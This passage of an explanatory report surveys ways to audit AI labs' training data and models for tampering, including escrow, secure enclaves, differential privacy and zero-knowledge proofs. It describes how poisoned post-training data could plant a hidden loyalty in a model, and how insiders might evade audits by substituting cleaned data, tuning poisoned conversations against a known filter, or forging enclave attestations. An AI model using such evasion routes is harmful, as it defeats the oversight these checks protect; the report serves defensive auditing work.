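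An auditor looking for tampering would need to change several of these terms. The order requires OpenAI to show the data "as maintained" in the ordinary course of business, but gives the inspectors no hash from the time of training to check it against. OpenAI also approves the inspectors' software and sees every passage they ask to take away. This may be acceptable in a copyright case, where both sides know which articles are at issue, but an executive suspected of tampering would see from those requests how close the auditor was to finding it. The auditor's programs and results should also be on a computer that the lab's engineers can't alter.

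### Remote queries on a private dataset

An auditor can also send a program to the data and receive only its results. The research group EleutherAI and the nonprofit OpenMined demonstrated this with PySyft, OpenMined's software for working with data that its owner doesn't want to share. EleutherAI played the developer and hosted a private training dataset of more than 200,000 documents. Most were ordinary web text, but some came from a non-public collection, supplied by the UK's AI Safety Institute, with many documents about three biological agents. The evaluator wanted to know whether the training data contained information about these agents, which were relatively harmless stand-ins for dangerous ones. The procedure had five steps:

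1. The evaluator received mock data with the same structure as the real data but invented contents.
2. The evaluator wrote a search program and tested it on the mock data.
3. EleutherAI reviewed the program, and could ask for changes or reject it.
4. The approved program ran on the real data.
5. EleutherAI inspected the roughly 60 documents that the program had flagged and released only a summary.

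The program used TF-IDF, a method that ranks documents by how often they contain a search term, with more weight for terms that are rare elsewhere. The results varied widely:

| Search term | Share of flagged documents that were relevant | Share of relevant documents found |
|---|---|---|
| "subtilis" (a soil bacterium) | 79% | 79% |
| "influenza" | 21% | 57% |
| "RSV" (a respiratory virus) | 11% | 60% |

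The search was good enough for its purpose, which was to show that the dataset contained material on these agents. But a keyword search would work much less well on poisoned conversations, because the auditor may not know any suspicious words to search for. The organizers could measure what the search had missed because they knew which documents were relevant. An auditor querying a lab's data wouldn't know this, so OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs’ training data* advises evaluators to measure how well their search performs beforehand.

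Both organizations list as an unsolved problem how the evaluator can be sure that the program ran as written and on the promised data. A dishonest developer could run it on a cleaned copy of the data or make up the summary, and a Merkle root alone wouldn't prevent either. The review step also shows the developer what the auditor is looking for.

### An escrow for nuclear declarations

A lab may be more willing to make a complete declaration if it can reveal the contents gradually. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2019) describes such an arrangement for nuclear disarmament, using North Korea as an example. The United States had asked North Korea for a full list of its nuclear weapons and facilities early in the process. For North Korea, this would mean handing over a list of targets that would remain useful if the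 talks collapsed.

Their solution is for North Korea to complete the list at the outset and publish only the root of a Merkle tree. They lay a grid over a map of the country, with lines one minute of latitude or longitude apart:

7 × 6 × 60² = 151,200 points

Each point has its own leaf, and the point's two coordinates, written in binary, give the 18 left or right turns from the root to that leaf. The leaf commits either to a description of the site at that point or to the statement that there is none. The researchers expect only 100 to 200 sites, so nearly all leaves would commit to the statement that there is no site, but nobody could tell which ones without opening them.

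A site's description has two levels. The outer message contains the type of facility, its coordinates and status, the hash of the inner message, and two random numbers. One random number comes from North Korea, and the other comes from the inspectors to prove that the commitment isn't older than they are told. The inner message gives the number of warheads and missiles and the amounts and composition of uranium and plutonium. It needs its own salt, a random value that prevents anyone from working out the contents by hashing guesses.

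In a freeze on weapons production, the process would run as follows:

1. North Korea lists every site and its inventory, publishes the root and agrees not to move weapons between sites. Satellites can watch for movements.
2. It opens the outer message for one site, which shows what and where the site is.
3. Shortly before an inspection, it opens the inner message.
4. Inspectors visit the site, compare it with the declaration and tag the weapons.
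5. If the talks make progress, North Korea opens the next site.

North Korea would probably want inspections to begin with sites that are already known, while the United States would learn more from a random choice. Suppose North Korea declares 150 sites and gives false inventories for 10 of them. Twenty random inspections would have a 77% chance of including at least one of the 10. If North Korea chose the 20 sites, it could avoid those 10.

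Even if every declared site is described correctly, the list may be incomplete. If the United States suspects activity at a site that may be undeclared, it names the coordinates, and North Korea has to open the leaf for that location. If the leaf contains a declared site, that site can wait for its scheduled inspection. If the leaf is empty, North Korea must allow a special inspection. The risk of being caught gives North Korea a reason to declare everything at the start.

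#### What carries over to AI training

Dividing a leaf into levels works well for training artifacts. For a reward model, the outer message could give its size, its base model and the training steps in which the lab used it. A second message could contain the rubric and grading prompt, and a third could contain the weights. Auditors could open the outer messages in every audit and open the weights only if something in the rubric looked wrong.

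Indexing the map by computing cluster and day could help an auditor find runs that the lab never registered, which the log alone can't reveal. A lab with 20 clusters would make one leaf for each cluster and day, or 7,300 leaves a year, and state in each which training run used the cluster, if any. Suppose electricity records show that cluster 7 was busy on 14 May. The auditor can ask for that leaf, and if it is empty, the lab has to explain an undeclared run.

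A lab could also start depositing declarations before any law requires it. *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification* (Glaser and Philippe, 2017) argues that states should commit to their inventories early because the records could later establish the history of individual warheads. Similarly, declarations from 2026 would let a lab show in 2030 where an older reward model came from.

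Despite its name, the escrow involves no third party, and North Korea keeps the declaration itself. This is tolerable because a missile base still exists if the declaration is lost, and inspectors can still ask to see it. An AI lab, however, can erase a dataset in minutes and leave nothing to inspect, so it needs to deposit its artifacts with a third party as well as make the staged commitment.

### Checking that an encrypted deposit isn't noise

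Properly encrypted data looks random, so a custodian can't tell an encrypted dataset from 60 TB of random bytes. A lab could deposit random bytes, log their Merkle root and pass every check until someone needs the files.

Businesses have a similar problem with software. A company that depends on a supplier's program may have the supplier deposit the source code with an escrow agent, which releases it if, for example, the supplier goes bankrupt. Suppliers often leave out something essential, so escrow agents offer tests of increasing depth. Each has a counterpart for training artifacts:

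| Test of a software deposit | Counterpart for a training deposit |
|---|---|
| Check that the files open and match the inventory | Decrypt a random sample and check it against the declaration's root |
| Build the program from the deposited source code | Build the training program on a clean computer |
| Compare the result with the program the customer uses | Compare its hash with the one the lab declared |
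| Install the program and try it out | Resume training from a deposited checkpoint and compare the result with the next one |

Software escrow agents mainly guard against careless mistakes, such as a missing library. An auditor of an AI lab must also guard against deliberate tampering with the deposit, so it should pick artifacts at random to check.

#### Random test openings

After the lab has logged both roots, a public randomness beacon picks, say, 300 items. The key holder computes the keys for these items from *K* and sends them to the auditor, who decrypts the items and checks them against the declaration. The lab shouldn't supply the keys, because it could give the auditor correct ones after giving the key holder a useless *K*. If 1% of the deposited items are noise, the auditor has a 95% chance of finding at least one of them in a sample of 300.

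Spot checks will almost certainly miss a small gap, such as the one an insider could create by replacing just the 250 poisoned documents in a billion with noise. But when somebody eventually opens the whole deposit, those 250 items will be the only ones that fail the check. Investigators won't be able to read them, but they'll know which items to ask about. The contract should treat such items as a failed audit, because otherwise the insider would lose nothing by trying.

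The key holder and custodian could check every file instead of a sample if they are willing to bring the key and the files together for a day. On an isolated computer, they could decrypt everything, recompute the declaration's root, report whether it matches, and erase the disks.

#### Verifiable encryption

An escrow agent that keeps its decryption key in a vault can't take part in frequent tests. With verifiable encryption, the lab can prove to the auditor that a message encrypted for the agent contains the right *K*, without revealing *K* or needing the agent's help.

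One version uses a public number *g* in an arithmetic where anyone can compute *g*ᴷ from *K* but nobody can feasibly work backward. The lab gives the auditor *y* = *g*ᴷ. They then repeat these steps:

1. The lab picks a random number *u* and sends the auditor *t* = *g*ᵘ. It also sends encryptions of *u* and of *u* + *K*, both of which only the agent can decrypt.
2. The auditor tosses a coin to choose one of the two encryptions. The lab reveals the number inside it and the randomness used to encrypt it, so that the auditor can repeat the encryption.
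3. If the number is *u*, the auditor checks that *g* raised to it gives *t*. If it is *u* + *K*, the result must be *t* × *y*.

Each number looks random by itself. The agent can later decrypt the other one and subtract to obtain *K*. A lab that puts a false number into one of the encryptions has a 50% chance of escaping detection in each round. Its chance of escaping detection in all of 40 rounds is about one in a trillion.

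The proof covers only the short key *K*. To connect *K* to the data, the lab can use a verifiable random function to derive the item keys from it, and the auditor can check the results against *y*. Random test openings then show that these keys decrypt the right documents. In the long term, a large quantum computer could compute *K* from *y*, so the auditor should keep *y* confidential, or the lab should use a method designed to resist such computers.

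#### A trial rebuild

A deposit can match its root and still be useless because the lab left something out of the declaration. To check for omissions, the auditor loads the deposit onto a computer that has no network connection and none of the lab's software. The auditor builds the training program, loads a checkpoint with its optimizer state, runs the next 100 steps with the deposited data, and compares the result with a checkpoint the lab logged. This would reveal, for example, that the program downloads an internal library at startup, or that the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, is missing. An exact match requires the same type of chip and software versions, or one of the methods for controlling rounding.

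### One more place to steal from

A lab's strongest reason to refuse a deposit is that it gives thieves another target. OpenAI made this argument in the California authors' case, where the plaintiffs wanted a complete dataset used to train GPT-4 and OpenAI offered only the documents of at least 20,000 words. Debevoise's *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up as AI Developer Ordered to Produce Training Data* (2025) reports that OpenAI objected to exposing the full dataset on a less secure system. The judge ordered OpenAI to hand it over anyway, but also ordered the parties to file an updated security protocol under seal.

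The size of a deposit gives little protection. These estimates assume 4 KB per conversation, four bytes per token and a connection of one gigabit per second:

| Artifact | Size | Time to copy |
|---|---|---|
| 60,000 post-training conversations | 240 MB | 2 seconds |
| Reward model with 70 billion parameters, two bytes each | 140 GB | 19 minutes |
| 12 weekly checkpoints of a 400-billion-parameter model, weights only | 9.6 TB | 21 hours |
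| The same checkpoints with optimizer state, at 14 bytes per parameter | 67 TB | 6 days |
| Pretraining data of 15 trillion tokens | 60 TB | 6 days |

The pretraining data and the full checkpoints fit on seven 20 TB hard drives, which one person could carry out in a backpack. Storage is therefore a minor obstacle unless the lab wants to deposit the weights from every training step.

Depositing a readable copy is the riskiest option. If thieves have a 5% chance each year of breaking into the auditor's computers, the chance that they succeed at least once in ten years is about 40%. The stolen filters and reward model would help them write poisoned training data for the lab's next model.

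If the deposited copy is encrypted, thieves need both the files and the key to read it. If each has a 5% chance of leaking in any year, and the two risks are independent, the chance that both leak in the same year is 0.25%. But thieves who copy the files in 2027 can use a key that leaks in 2034, and the chance that both leak at some point over ten years is 16%. Changing the key doesn't protect files that have already been stolen. The lab can lower the risk by splitting the key among several holders and by agreeing on a date when the custodian and the key holders will destroy what they hold.

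A sealed copy adds the least risk, because the files never leave a building the lab already has to protect. An inspection room also keeps the files there, but an auditor can memorize a two-line grading prompt. Weights are too large to memorize, so a dishonest auditor would have to extract them through a computer. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* describes it as unclear how well even an audit inside secure enclaves would prevent this.

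The lab can choose a different form of deposit for each artifact. Pretraining data comes largely from the public web, so leaving an encrypted copy with an outside custodian seems a reasonable risk. Weights would be safer as a sealed copy kept at the lab. The post-training conversations are the hardest case because they are the most useful to an auditor and the quickest to steal. An encrypted copy outside the lab would preserve them, and an auditor could read them in an inspection room but couldn't steal all 60,000 by memorizing them.

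## Letting an auditor's program run on secret artifacts inside a secure enclave

An auditor may be able to check whether somebody poisoned 60,000 post-training conversations without reading them, by writing a program that scans them and outputs only how many look suspicious. EleutherAI and OpenMined's trial worked this way, but the evaluator had no proof that the developer had run the right program on the right data.

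A secure enclave can supply that proof. It is a hardware-isolated area of a processor, designed so that even the machine's operators cannot read or alter what is inside. The hardware also signs a statement, called an attestation, that identifies the program running there.

### One audit from start to finish

Suppose a custodian holds the encrypted conversations and a different organization holds the opening key *K*. The audit could then go as follows:

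1. The lab and the auditor agree on a program. It has a small language model rate each conversation and returns the number with the top rating. Both sides build the program from the same source code and check that they get the same hash, *m*.
2. The operator of the machine loads the program into an enclave, and the hardware hashes what it has loaded.
3. The program creates a fresh pair of keys. The private key never leaves the enclave.
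4. The hardware signs an attestation that contains the hash, the public key and a random number from the auditor. The random number prevents anyone from reusing an old attestation.
5. The key holder's server checks the signature against the chip maker's certificates and compares the hash with *m*. If both are right, it encrypts *K* with the enclave's public key and sends it.
6. The program decrypts the conversations, recomputes their Merkle root and compares it with the root in the transparency log. If the two differ, it stops.
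7. The program rates the conversations and returns one number. The hardware signs a second attestation that covers *m*, the root and the number.
8. The enclave shuts down and its memory is wiped.

Most of this sequence comes from *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025), which proposes it for testing a model. There, the model's owner checks the attestation and sends the encrypted model. With a deposit, the key holder does both instead, so the lab can't stall the audit.

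Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, write the claim behind such an attestation as *r* = *f*(*x*, *s*), meaning that a public program *f* produced the result *r* from a public input *x* and a secret input *s*. They used attestations to prove that a chatbot's answers had passed through a safety filter. When they altered the filter's code, the attestation or the answer, the check failed in all 210 trials. Producing an attestation took about a tenth of a second. But their attestation doesn't identify *s*, so without Step 6, a lab could supply a cleaned dataset in an audit.

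An insider who can read the program in step 1 can also test poisoned conversations against it until they pass. Jin and colleagues warn of the same problem with public safety filters. The auditor can avoid it by supplying the names and prompts to search for as a second encrypted input, much as Schnabl and colleagues keep the auditor's test questions secret from the lab. The public part of the program should then fix the form of the answer, so that the secret part can't leak anything else.

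### Processors, GPUs and training inside the enclave

Early enclaves, such as Intel's SGX, protected a single program. Intel's newer TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory and keeps other software out of it. This protection doesn't extend to an ordinary GPU, which does most of the computation for a large model.

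Some recent GPUs also have enclaves. NVIDIA's H100 measures its firmware and settings and signs its own attestation. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) combines this attestation with Intel TDX, which isolates a virtual machine. The virtual machine and the GPU agree on encryption keys when they start, and the processor's attestation includes the GPU's. An auditor can therefore tell if somebody has connected an unprotected GPU.

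According to *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (Ge, Qu and colleagues, 2026), only the newest platforms, such as NVIDIA's B200, fully support enclaves across processor and GPU. The H100 and H200 encrypt data on its way to and from the GPU, which slows training considerably. Older models such as the A100 have no enclave.

If the training itself runs inside an enclave, one attestation can link the declared data to the finished weights. Nobody has to replay training steps on another machine, so differences in rounding no longer matter. Enclaves could also help with reinforcement learning, where an insider might log only the answers that suit him. If the attested program generates the answers, grades them and updates the weights, it will keep every answer unless its code is written to discard some. Results from a web search would still come from outside the enclave.

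Training data usually doesn't fit in protected memory, so the program reads it from a disk that the operator controls. The operator could let the program hash a clean file and then swap the file before training starts. Chantasantitam and colleagues prevent this by hashing each record at the moment the program reads it. But training reads the records in random order, and an ordinary running hash would be different for each order. They therefore use a multiset hash, which turns each record *dᵢ* and its position *i* into a large number and multiplies the numbers together:

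MSH = *h*(*d*₁ ‖ 1) × *h*(*d*₂ ‖ 2) × … × *h*(*dₙ* ‖ *n*) mod *q*

Here *q* is a large prime. The product changes if a record is different, but not if the records are multiplied in a different order. Including each record's position prevents the disk from returning record 7 when the program requests record 9. Since the product doesn't show the order in which the records were used in training, the declared configuration must fix the random seed.

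This value differs from the hash in the lab's declaration. To connect the two, an attested program reads the dataset once, computes both and attests that they came from the same data. This took 337.5 seconds for a hundredth of BookCorpus, a collection of text from novels. At that rate, the full collection would take about nine hours.

### What people have built so far

Schnabl and colleagues ran Llama-3.1-8B, an openly available model with 8 billion parameters, in Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. They compressed it to four bits per weight and gave it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. These enclaves can't use a GPU, so the model ran at 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 on a GPU. Each 100,000 tokens cost $5.80, about 48 times the $0.12 cost on a GPU, although they report a ratio of 21.7 in the text. They expect enclaves with GPUs to lower the cost ratio to as little as 5.

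Even the higher cost is affordable for a small audit. If the model wrote a 20-token rating for each of 60,000 conversations, the output would cost about $70, but one machine would need at least a week to produce it. Compression is a bigger drawback when the model itself is being audited, because the auditor is testing a somewhat different model. The compressed model answered 51.4% of general knowledge questions correctly, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed one. The enclave can at least attest that it made the compressed model from the original.

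Chantasantitam and colleagues trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model on all 74 million records of BookCorpus. Hashing and attestation added 5.9% to the training time with the data on disk, and 0.01% with the data in memory. They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on about 52,000 examples, training only a small add-on to the model, and the overhead was at most 1.4%. Preparing data stored on disk for training took about 60% longer, because each record needs little computation apart from the hashing. These figures exclude any slowdown from the enclave itself, because the baseline runs also took place in one. The experiments used a single GPU, and training across many machines remains future work.

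For labs with older hardware, Ge and colleagues run a trusted enclave on the processor and do the heavy computation on an unprotected GPU. At each step, the GPU calculates the correction to the weights, and the enclave applies it to the official weights, which it holds. To check the GPU, the enclave recalculates the correction at random steps that it chooses in secret. Rounding makes even honest results differ slightly, so the enclave adds up the differences it finds and stops the run if the total grows too large. This prevents a cheat from making a small change at every step. The training data is unprotected on the GPU, but this hardly matters when the lab already owns the data.

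They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large and GPT-2-medium, each with roughly 350 million parameters. The largest dataset, MNLI, has about 393,000 sentence pairs. Training took 4.4% to 14.9% longer than on a GPU alone, while training entirely in a processor enclave took 8.0 to 9.2 times as long.

The scheme tolerates up to 50 falsified steps because, in the scenario it assumes, the company wants a more accurate model and gains little from so few. An insider who wants to plant a loyalty may need fewer. If the enclave checked 6% of the steps, it would have a 95% chance of catching 50 falsified steps but only a 46% chance of catching ten. The enclave also limits the size of each correction, but nobody has tested whether ten corrections within that limit can plant a loyalty.

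Two other systems produce signed records of training without enclaves. *Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) presents one of them, AICert, a proof of concept by the Future of Life Institute and the startup Mithril Security. AICert uses a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip found in most servers, to record a hash of each piece of software as the machine starts and then to tie the training inputs to the resulting weights. It covers only fine-tuning with public data on Microsoft's Azure cloud. It has had no outside security audit, and a TPM doesn't hide data from the machine's operator.

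In *AIBoMGen*, Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues (2026) instead trust whoever runs the training platform. Users upload their data and settings but can't run their own code. The platform trains the model by a fixed procedure, hashes everything and signs the record. This would work for an auditor only if someone other than the lab ran the platform, and Vandendriessche and colleagues suggest that a government consumer protection agency could back it. A leading lab would find the platform far too restrictive because it accepts only standard classification and regression tasks.

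| System | What protects the computation | Largest model and dataset | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schnabl and colleagues | Processor enclave | 8 billion parameters, 500 prompts per benchmark | About 48 times the cost of a GPU |
| Chantasantitam and colleagues | Processor and GPU enclaves | Fine-tuning: 8 billion parameters, 52,000 examples. Full training: 124 million parameters, 74 million records | Up to 1.4% for fine-tuning and 5.9% for full training, plus the enclave's own cost |
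| Ge and colleagues | Processor enclave that checks an ordinary GPU | About 350 million parameters, 393,000 sentence pairs | 4.4–14.9% |
| Aguirre and Millet | TPM | Fine-tuning on public data, no sizes given | No figure given |
| Vandendriessche and colleagues | A neutral platform | Classification and regression on tables and images | Negligible, by their account |

### What an attestation depends on

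An auditor who relies on an attestation is trusting five things:

- The chip maker. It designs the enclave and certifies the keys that sign attestations, so it could make a false attestation look genuine. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on several makers' hardware. A forger would then have to defeat every maker's enclave, but a thief would need to break only one to steal the artifacts.
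- The signing keys. Anyone who extracts one can attest to a program that never ran.
- The firmware, the built-in software that measures programs and handles the keys. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how researchers used software alone to extract the root secret behind the attestation keys on one generation of AMD server processors.
- The agreed program. Attestation shows which code the enclave loaded and doesn't show that the code is correct, as *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's enclaves, points out. If the program has a bug that lets a booby-trapped model file run commands, the lab could change the result without changing the program's hash.
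- The physical site. The primer also lists whoever houses the machine among the trusted parties, because they could attack the hardware directly.

The operator of a machine can also try to spy on an enclave using only software. TDXRay, a 2026 research project, studies what a malicious cloud operator can do to Intel TDX this way. Its researchers notified Intel and several AI companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, in November 2025.

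### The physical attacks of 2025

In 2025, several research groups showed that a person with physical access to a server can extract secrets from its enclaves. The first attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, worked on an older type of memory. TEE.fail, published in October, also worked on the newest Intel and AMD enclaves. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) describes TEE.fail as cheap and simple.

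The attack matters to an auditor mainly because it can expose signing keys. According to the forum post *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, the researchers forged an Intel attestation with nonsensical contents that still passed Intel's check at the highest trust level. The researchers told SecurityWeek that the attack also breaks GPU attestation, because NVIDIA's GPU protection relies on the processor's enclave.

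Intel does not design its enclaves to withstand physical attacks of this type, according to its security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025). AMD takes the same position and plans no fix, according to The Hacker News (2025), which also reported that there was no evidence of anyone using the attack outside research. Sakurai (2026) explains in *TEE Anchor* that a real fix requires changing the processor's memory encryption hardware, and thinks that waiting for one is unrealistic.

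Vendors offer ways to check where a machine is instead. With Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements, the owner of a machine signs a certificate that contains the machine's unique identifier. AMD lets registered cloud providers use attestation keys that identify them. Sakurai proposes a version for all the major types of enclave:

1. An organization with well-guarded machines signs a certificate for each processor's identifier and publishes it.
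2. The auditor checks the attestation as usual and reads the processor's identifier from it.
3. The auditor looks for a matching certificate from the organization. This takes about five thousandths of a second.

An attestation forged with a stolen key contains the identifier of the processor the key came from. If the thief took the key from a processor of their own, the organization won't have certified that processor, and the auditor will reject the attestation. The key holder in the audit described earlier should make the same check before it releases *K*. Otherwise, a thief with one stolen signing key could pose as the agreed program and obtain *K*.

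### When the lab owns the machines

As Schneier explains, enclaves separate three roles. A cloud company runs the chip, a processor vendor secures it, and the customer controls the data. The cloud company usually has no stake in the result of a customer's computation and would lose business if customers caught it attacking their enclaves.

A lab that trains on its own machines is the suspect, and it controls both the chip and the data. Encrypted memory is little protection against it, because it already knows its own data. The lab might want a false attestation that a clean program trained on a clean dataset. To forge one, it needs the signing key of only one processor that the auditor accepts, and it can work on its machines in private for as long as it likes.

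Certificates of ownership don't solve this problem. Sakurai assumes that attackers have no physical access to the certified machines, but a lab's leaders can order someone to open any server in the building. Somebody else therefore has to guard the machines. If the auditor guards them alone, a dishonest auditor could attack the enclave and steal the lab's artifacts. The lab and the auditor could instead use a neutral data center, or keep the machines in a locked cage with a seal and a camera from each of them.

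Ansari (2026) argues in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that governance hardware should be tamper-evident, so that inspectors can tell if someone has interfered with it. Ansari considers this a more appropriate standard than requiring hardware nobody can break into, and compares it to international nuclear inspections. But a seal can't reveal that somebody extracted a key before the machine went into the cage, so the auditor should buy the machine from a supplier the lab didn't choose and reset its keys on installation where the hardware allows it.

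These precautions are practical for an audit that needs one machine for a week, but much harder for a training run that fills a data center. They are easier for a lab that rents its computers, since the cloud company can certify them, but some large cloud companies own stakes in the labs they serve. For now, enclaves are better suited to checking datasets, graders and finished models than to proving how a lab trained a leading model.

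### What the answers can give away

Even a perfect enclave doesn't protect secrets that the agreed program reveals in its answers. Suppose the auditor asks how many of the 60,000 conversations mention a certain company and gets 412. The auditor then repeats the count without conversation 31,007 and gets 411. The auditor now knows that conversation 31,007 mentions the company. With enough such questions, the auditor could reconstruct the conversation's text.

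Limits on output protect large artifacts well but short ones poorly, because the size of each answer limits how much it can leak. A number between 0 and 60,000 carries at most 16 bits, or two characters of text, so a hundred such answers could reveal a grading prompt of 200 characters. A dishonest auditor would need about 120 million answers to extract all 60,000 conversations (240 MB), and about 70 billion to extract a 140 GB reward model.

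The lab and the auditor can agree on several limits beforehand:

- The number of questions.
- The form of each answer. "More than 50 conversations flagged" carries only one bit.
- A minimum size for any group the auditor asks about. The program must also refuse pairs of questions that differ by only a few conversations.
- A fixed time for releasing the answer, because a program could otherwise signal secrets through how long it runs.

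The program can also add random noise to its answers. Ge and colleagues give the standard definition of how much privacy this provides, known as differential privacy. Let *D* and *D′* be two datasets that differ by one record, and let *M* be a program with some randomness. For every set *S* of possible answers, the following must hold:

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ *e*^ε × Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*] + δ

With small values of ε and δ, adding or removing one record hardly changes the chance of any answer. For a count, such as the number of flagged conversations, the program can achieve δ = 0 by adding noise from a Laplace distribution of scale 1/ε. With ε = 0.1, the answer is typically off by 10 to 15, and adding or removing one conversation makes any answer at most 11% more likely. That error is small enough for the auditor to tell 300 flagged conversations from 50.

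An auditor who asked the same question 100 times and averaged the answers would remove most of the noise. The privacy losses add up, so 100 questions at ε = 0.1 amount to ε = 10, which is very weak protection. The lab can set a total in advance, such as ε = 1, which allows ten such questions. Noise hides individual records but not facts about the whole dataset, such as the share of conversations about mathematics. It also can't hide the wording of a grading prompt, since the prompt is a single text and not one record among many.

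The enclave has to generate the noise. If the lab added it, the lab could report a low number and attribute it to the noise. Ge and colleagues likewise have the enclave generate the noise in their training scheme, because a company could otherwise leave it out to get a better model. They cite a report that part of Apple's privacy system ran with the protection switched off.

Access to a trained model can also reveal secrets. Schnabl and colleagues acknowledge that users may be able to extract information about the weights of a model inside an enclave by sending it prompts. A model can also reveal which records it was trained on. Ge and colleagues tested an attack that tries to distinguish training records from unused ones. On two small datasets, the attack ranked a random training record above a random unused one 62% of the time for ordinary models and 50% to 52% of the time for models trained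 with differential privacy, compared with 50% for guessing.

Strict limits on output also make it harder for the auditor to find out what happened. Suppose the program reports that it flagged 75 of the 60,000 conversations. At a rate of one false alarm per thousand, about 60 of those would be harmless, so the count alone doesn't show whether any are poisoned. The auditor has to read the flagged conversations to find out, so someone must release their text.

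## Proving facts about secret artifacts with zero-knowledge proofs

An enclave gives an auditor little assurance if the lab owns the machine, but a zero-knowledge proof doesn't depend on hardware. The lab answers the auditor's question on its own computers and produces a proof, which is a file it could not feasibly have made if the answer were false. The auditor checks the proof and learns nothing about the lab's artifacts except the answer. The drawback is that producing a proof takes far more computation than finding the answer.

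### What the lab proves

Suppose the lab has published *c*₁, a commitment to its dataset *D*, and *c*₂, a commitment to the finished weights *W*. To prove that the data produced the model, it proves that it knows *D*, *W* and two salts *r*₁ and *r*₂ such that:

- Commit(*D*; *r*₁) = *c*₁
- Commit(*W*; *r*₂) = *c*₂
- *W* = Train(*D*)

Here Train is the declared training procedure, including its starting weights, settings and random seed. For a question about the data alone, the lab leaves out the weights and proves *F*(*D*) = *y*, where *F* is a program the auditor chooses, such as one that counts conversations about a certain politician, and *y* is the result. The commitments prevent the lab from running *F* on a cleaned copy of the dataset, a substitution that EleutherAI and OpenMined's remote queries could not rule out.

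The proof system must be sound, meaning the lab can't feasibly get a false statement accepted, and zero-knowledge, meaning the proof reveals only that the statement is true. Many systems are also succinct, meaning their proofs are short and quick to check. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, warn that people in the cryptocurrency business often call proofs "zero-knowledge" when they are merely succinct. A lab that used a merely succinct system by mistake could leak parts of its data.

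### How an auditor can check a sum without adding it up

Most of the computation in a neural network is matrix multiplication, and each entry in the resulting matrix is a long sum. Many proof systems therefore rely on the sumcheck protocol, which lets an auditor verify a sum without seeing all its terms.

Suppose the lab has committed to the numbers 1, 3, 4 and 10 and claims that they add up to 18. This formula gives the four numbers when *a* and *b* are each 0 or 1:

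*g*(*a*, *b*) = 1 + 2*a* + 3*b* + 4*ab*

The check goes as follows:

1. The lab adds *g*(*a*, 0) and *g*(*a*, 1) and sends the result, 5 + 8*a*.
2. The auditor puts in 0 and 1, gets 5 and 13, and confirms that they add up to 18. The auditor then picks a random value for *a*, say 7, for which the lab's expression gives 61.
3. The lab now has to justify 61. It sends *g*(7, *b*) = 15 + 31*b*.
4. The auditor puts in 0 and 1, gets 15 and 46, and confirms that they add up to 61. The auditor then picks a random value for *b*, say 5, which gives 170.
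5. The lab proves from its commitment that *g*(7, 5) = 170. This requires a special kind of commitment that the lab can open at any values of *a* and *b*.

If the lab had claimed a total of 20, it would have had to send a false expression in step 1. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so at a random *a* the false expression almost certainly gives a wrong value. The lab must then defend another false claim, which the commitment exposes in step 5. Real systems pick the random values from around 2²⁵⁵ possibilities, so a false claim has a negligible chance of passing by luck. Doubling the length of the list adds only one round, so a billion numbers take 30 rounds. To keep the numbers secret, the lab masks its messages with random values.

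### ZkAudit

Waiwitlikhit and colleagues built a system called ZkAudit that handles both kinds of statement. In the first stage, the lab proves how it trained the model:

1. It commits to each training example, sorts the commitments and publishes them.
2. A public source of random numbers determines the order of the examples.
3. The lab trains the model, starting from random weights or from a public model. For each batch, it proves that it calculated the corrections and the new weights properly.
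4. It publishes the proofs and a commitment to the final weights.

In the second stage, an auditor sends a program *F*. The lab runs it on the committed data and weights and publishes the answer with another proof.

The lab's data and weights stay secret, but everyone learns the model's architecture, meaning the number, type and size of its layers. Outsiders can also use the published commitments to count the training examples.

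The main test model was MobileNet v2, an image classifier with about 3.5 million parameters. Proving one training step on a single image took between 47.5 and 328 seconds, depending on the precision of the arithmetic. The proof was 9 KB and took about 10 milliseconds to check. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues used such timings to estimate the cost of proving whole training runs, without producing every proof. For the cheapest image classifier that came within 1% of its normal accuracy, proving the training run would cost $282.

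They also priced several questions that an auditor might ask in the second stage:

| Question | Data | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Does any training image closely resemble a copyright holder's image? | 1,020 flower photographs | $108 |
| Does a film recommender rank a given film suspiciously low? | A sample of 600 films, for an answer within 5 percentage points | $0.42 |
| The same, within 1 percentage point | A sample of 14,979 | $10.59 |
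| How would the recommendations change if the training had been different? | About 900,000 film ratings | $8,456, because the lab has to train twice |

The copyright question is close to what an auditor checking for tampering needs to ask, because it also covers altered copies that exact hashes miss. If *F* is a similarity test, the lab could prove that no conversation in its dataset resembles a known poisoned one, without revealing the dataset. *F* would have to check every conversation, not just a sample.

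The version of ZkAudit with the smallest proofs is also vulnerable because it needs public parameters made from secret random numbers. Anyone who knew all those numbers could forge proofs. More than 75 parties contributed to the parameters, which are safe if at least one party was honest. Another version of ZkAudit doesn't need such parameters.

### Fixed-point and floating-point arithmetic

Proof systems calculate with whole numbers, while GPUs train models in floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a limited number of digits and lets the decimal point move. Most systems therefore use fixed-point arithmetic, which multiplies every number by a scale factor and rounds the result to a whole number. With a factor of 1,000, 0.5 becomes 500.

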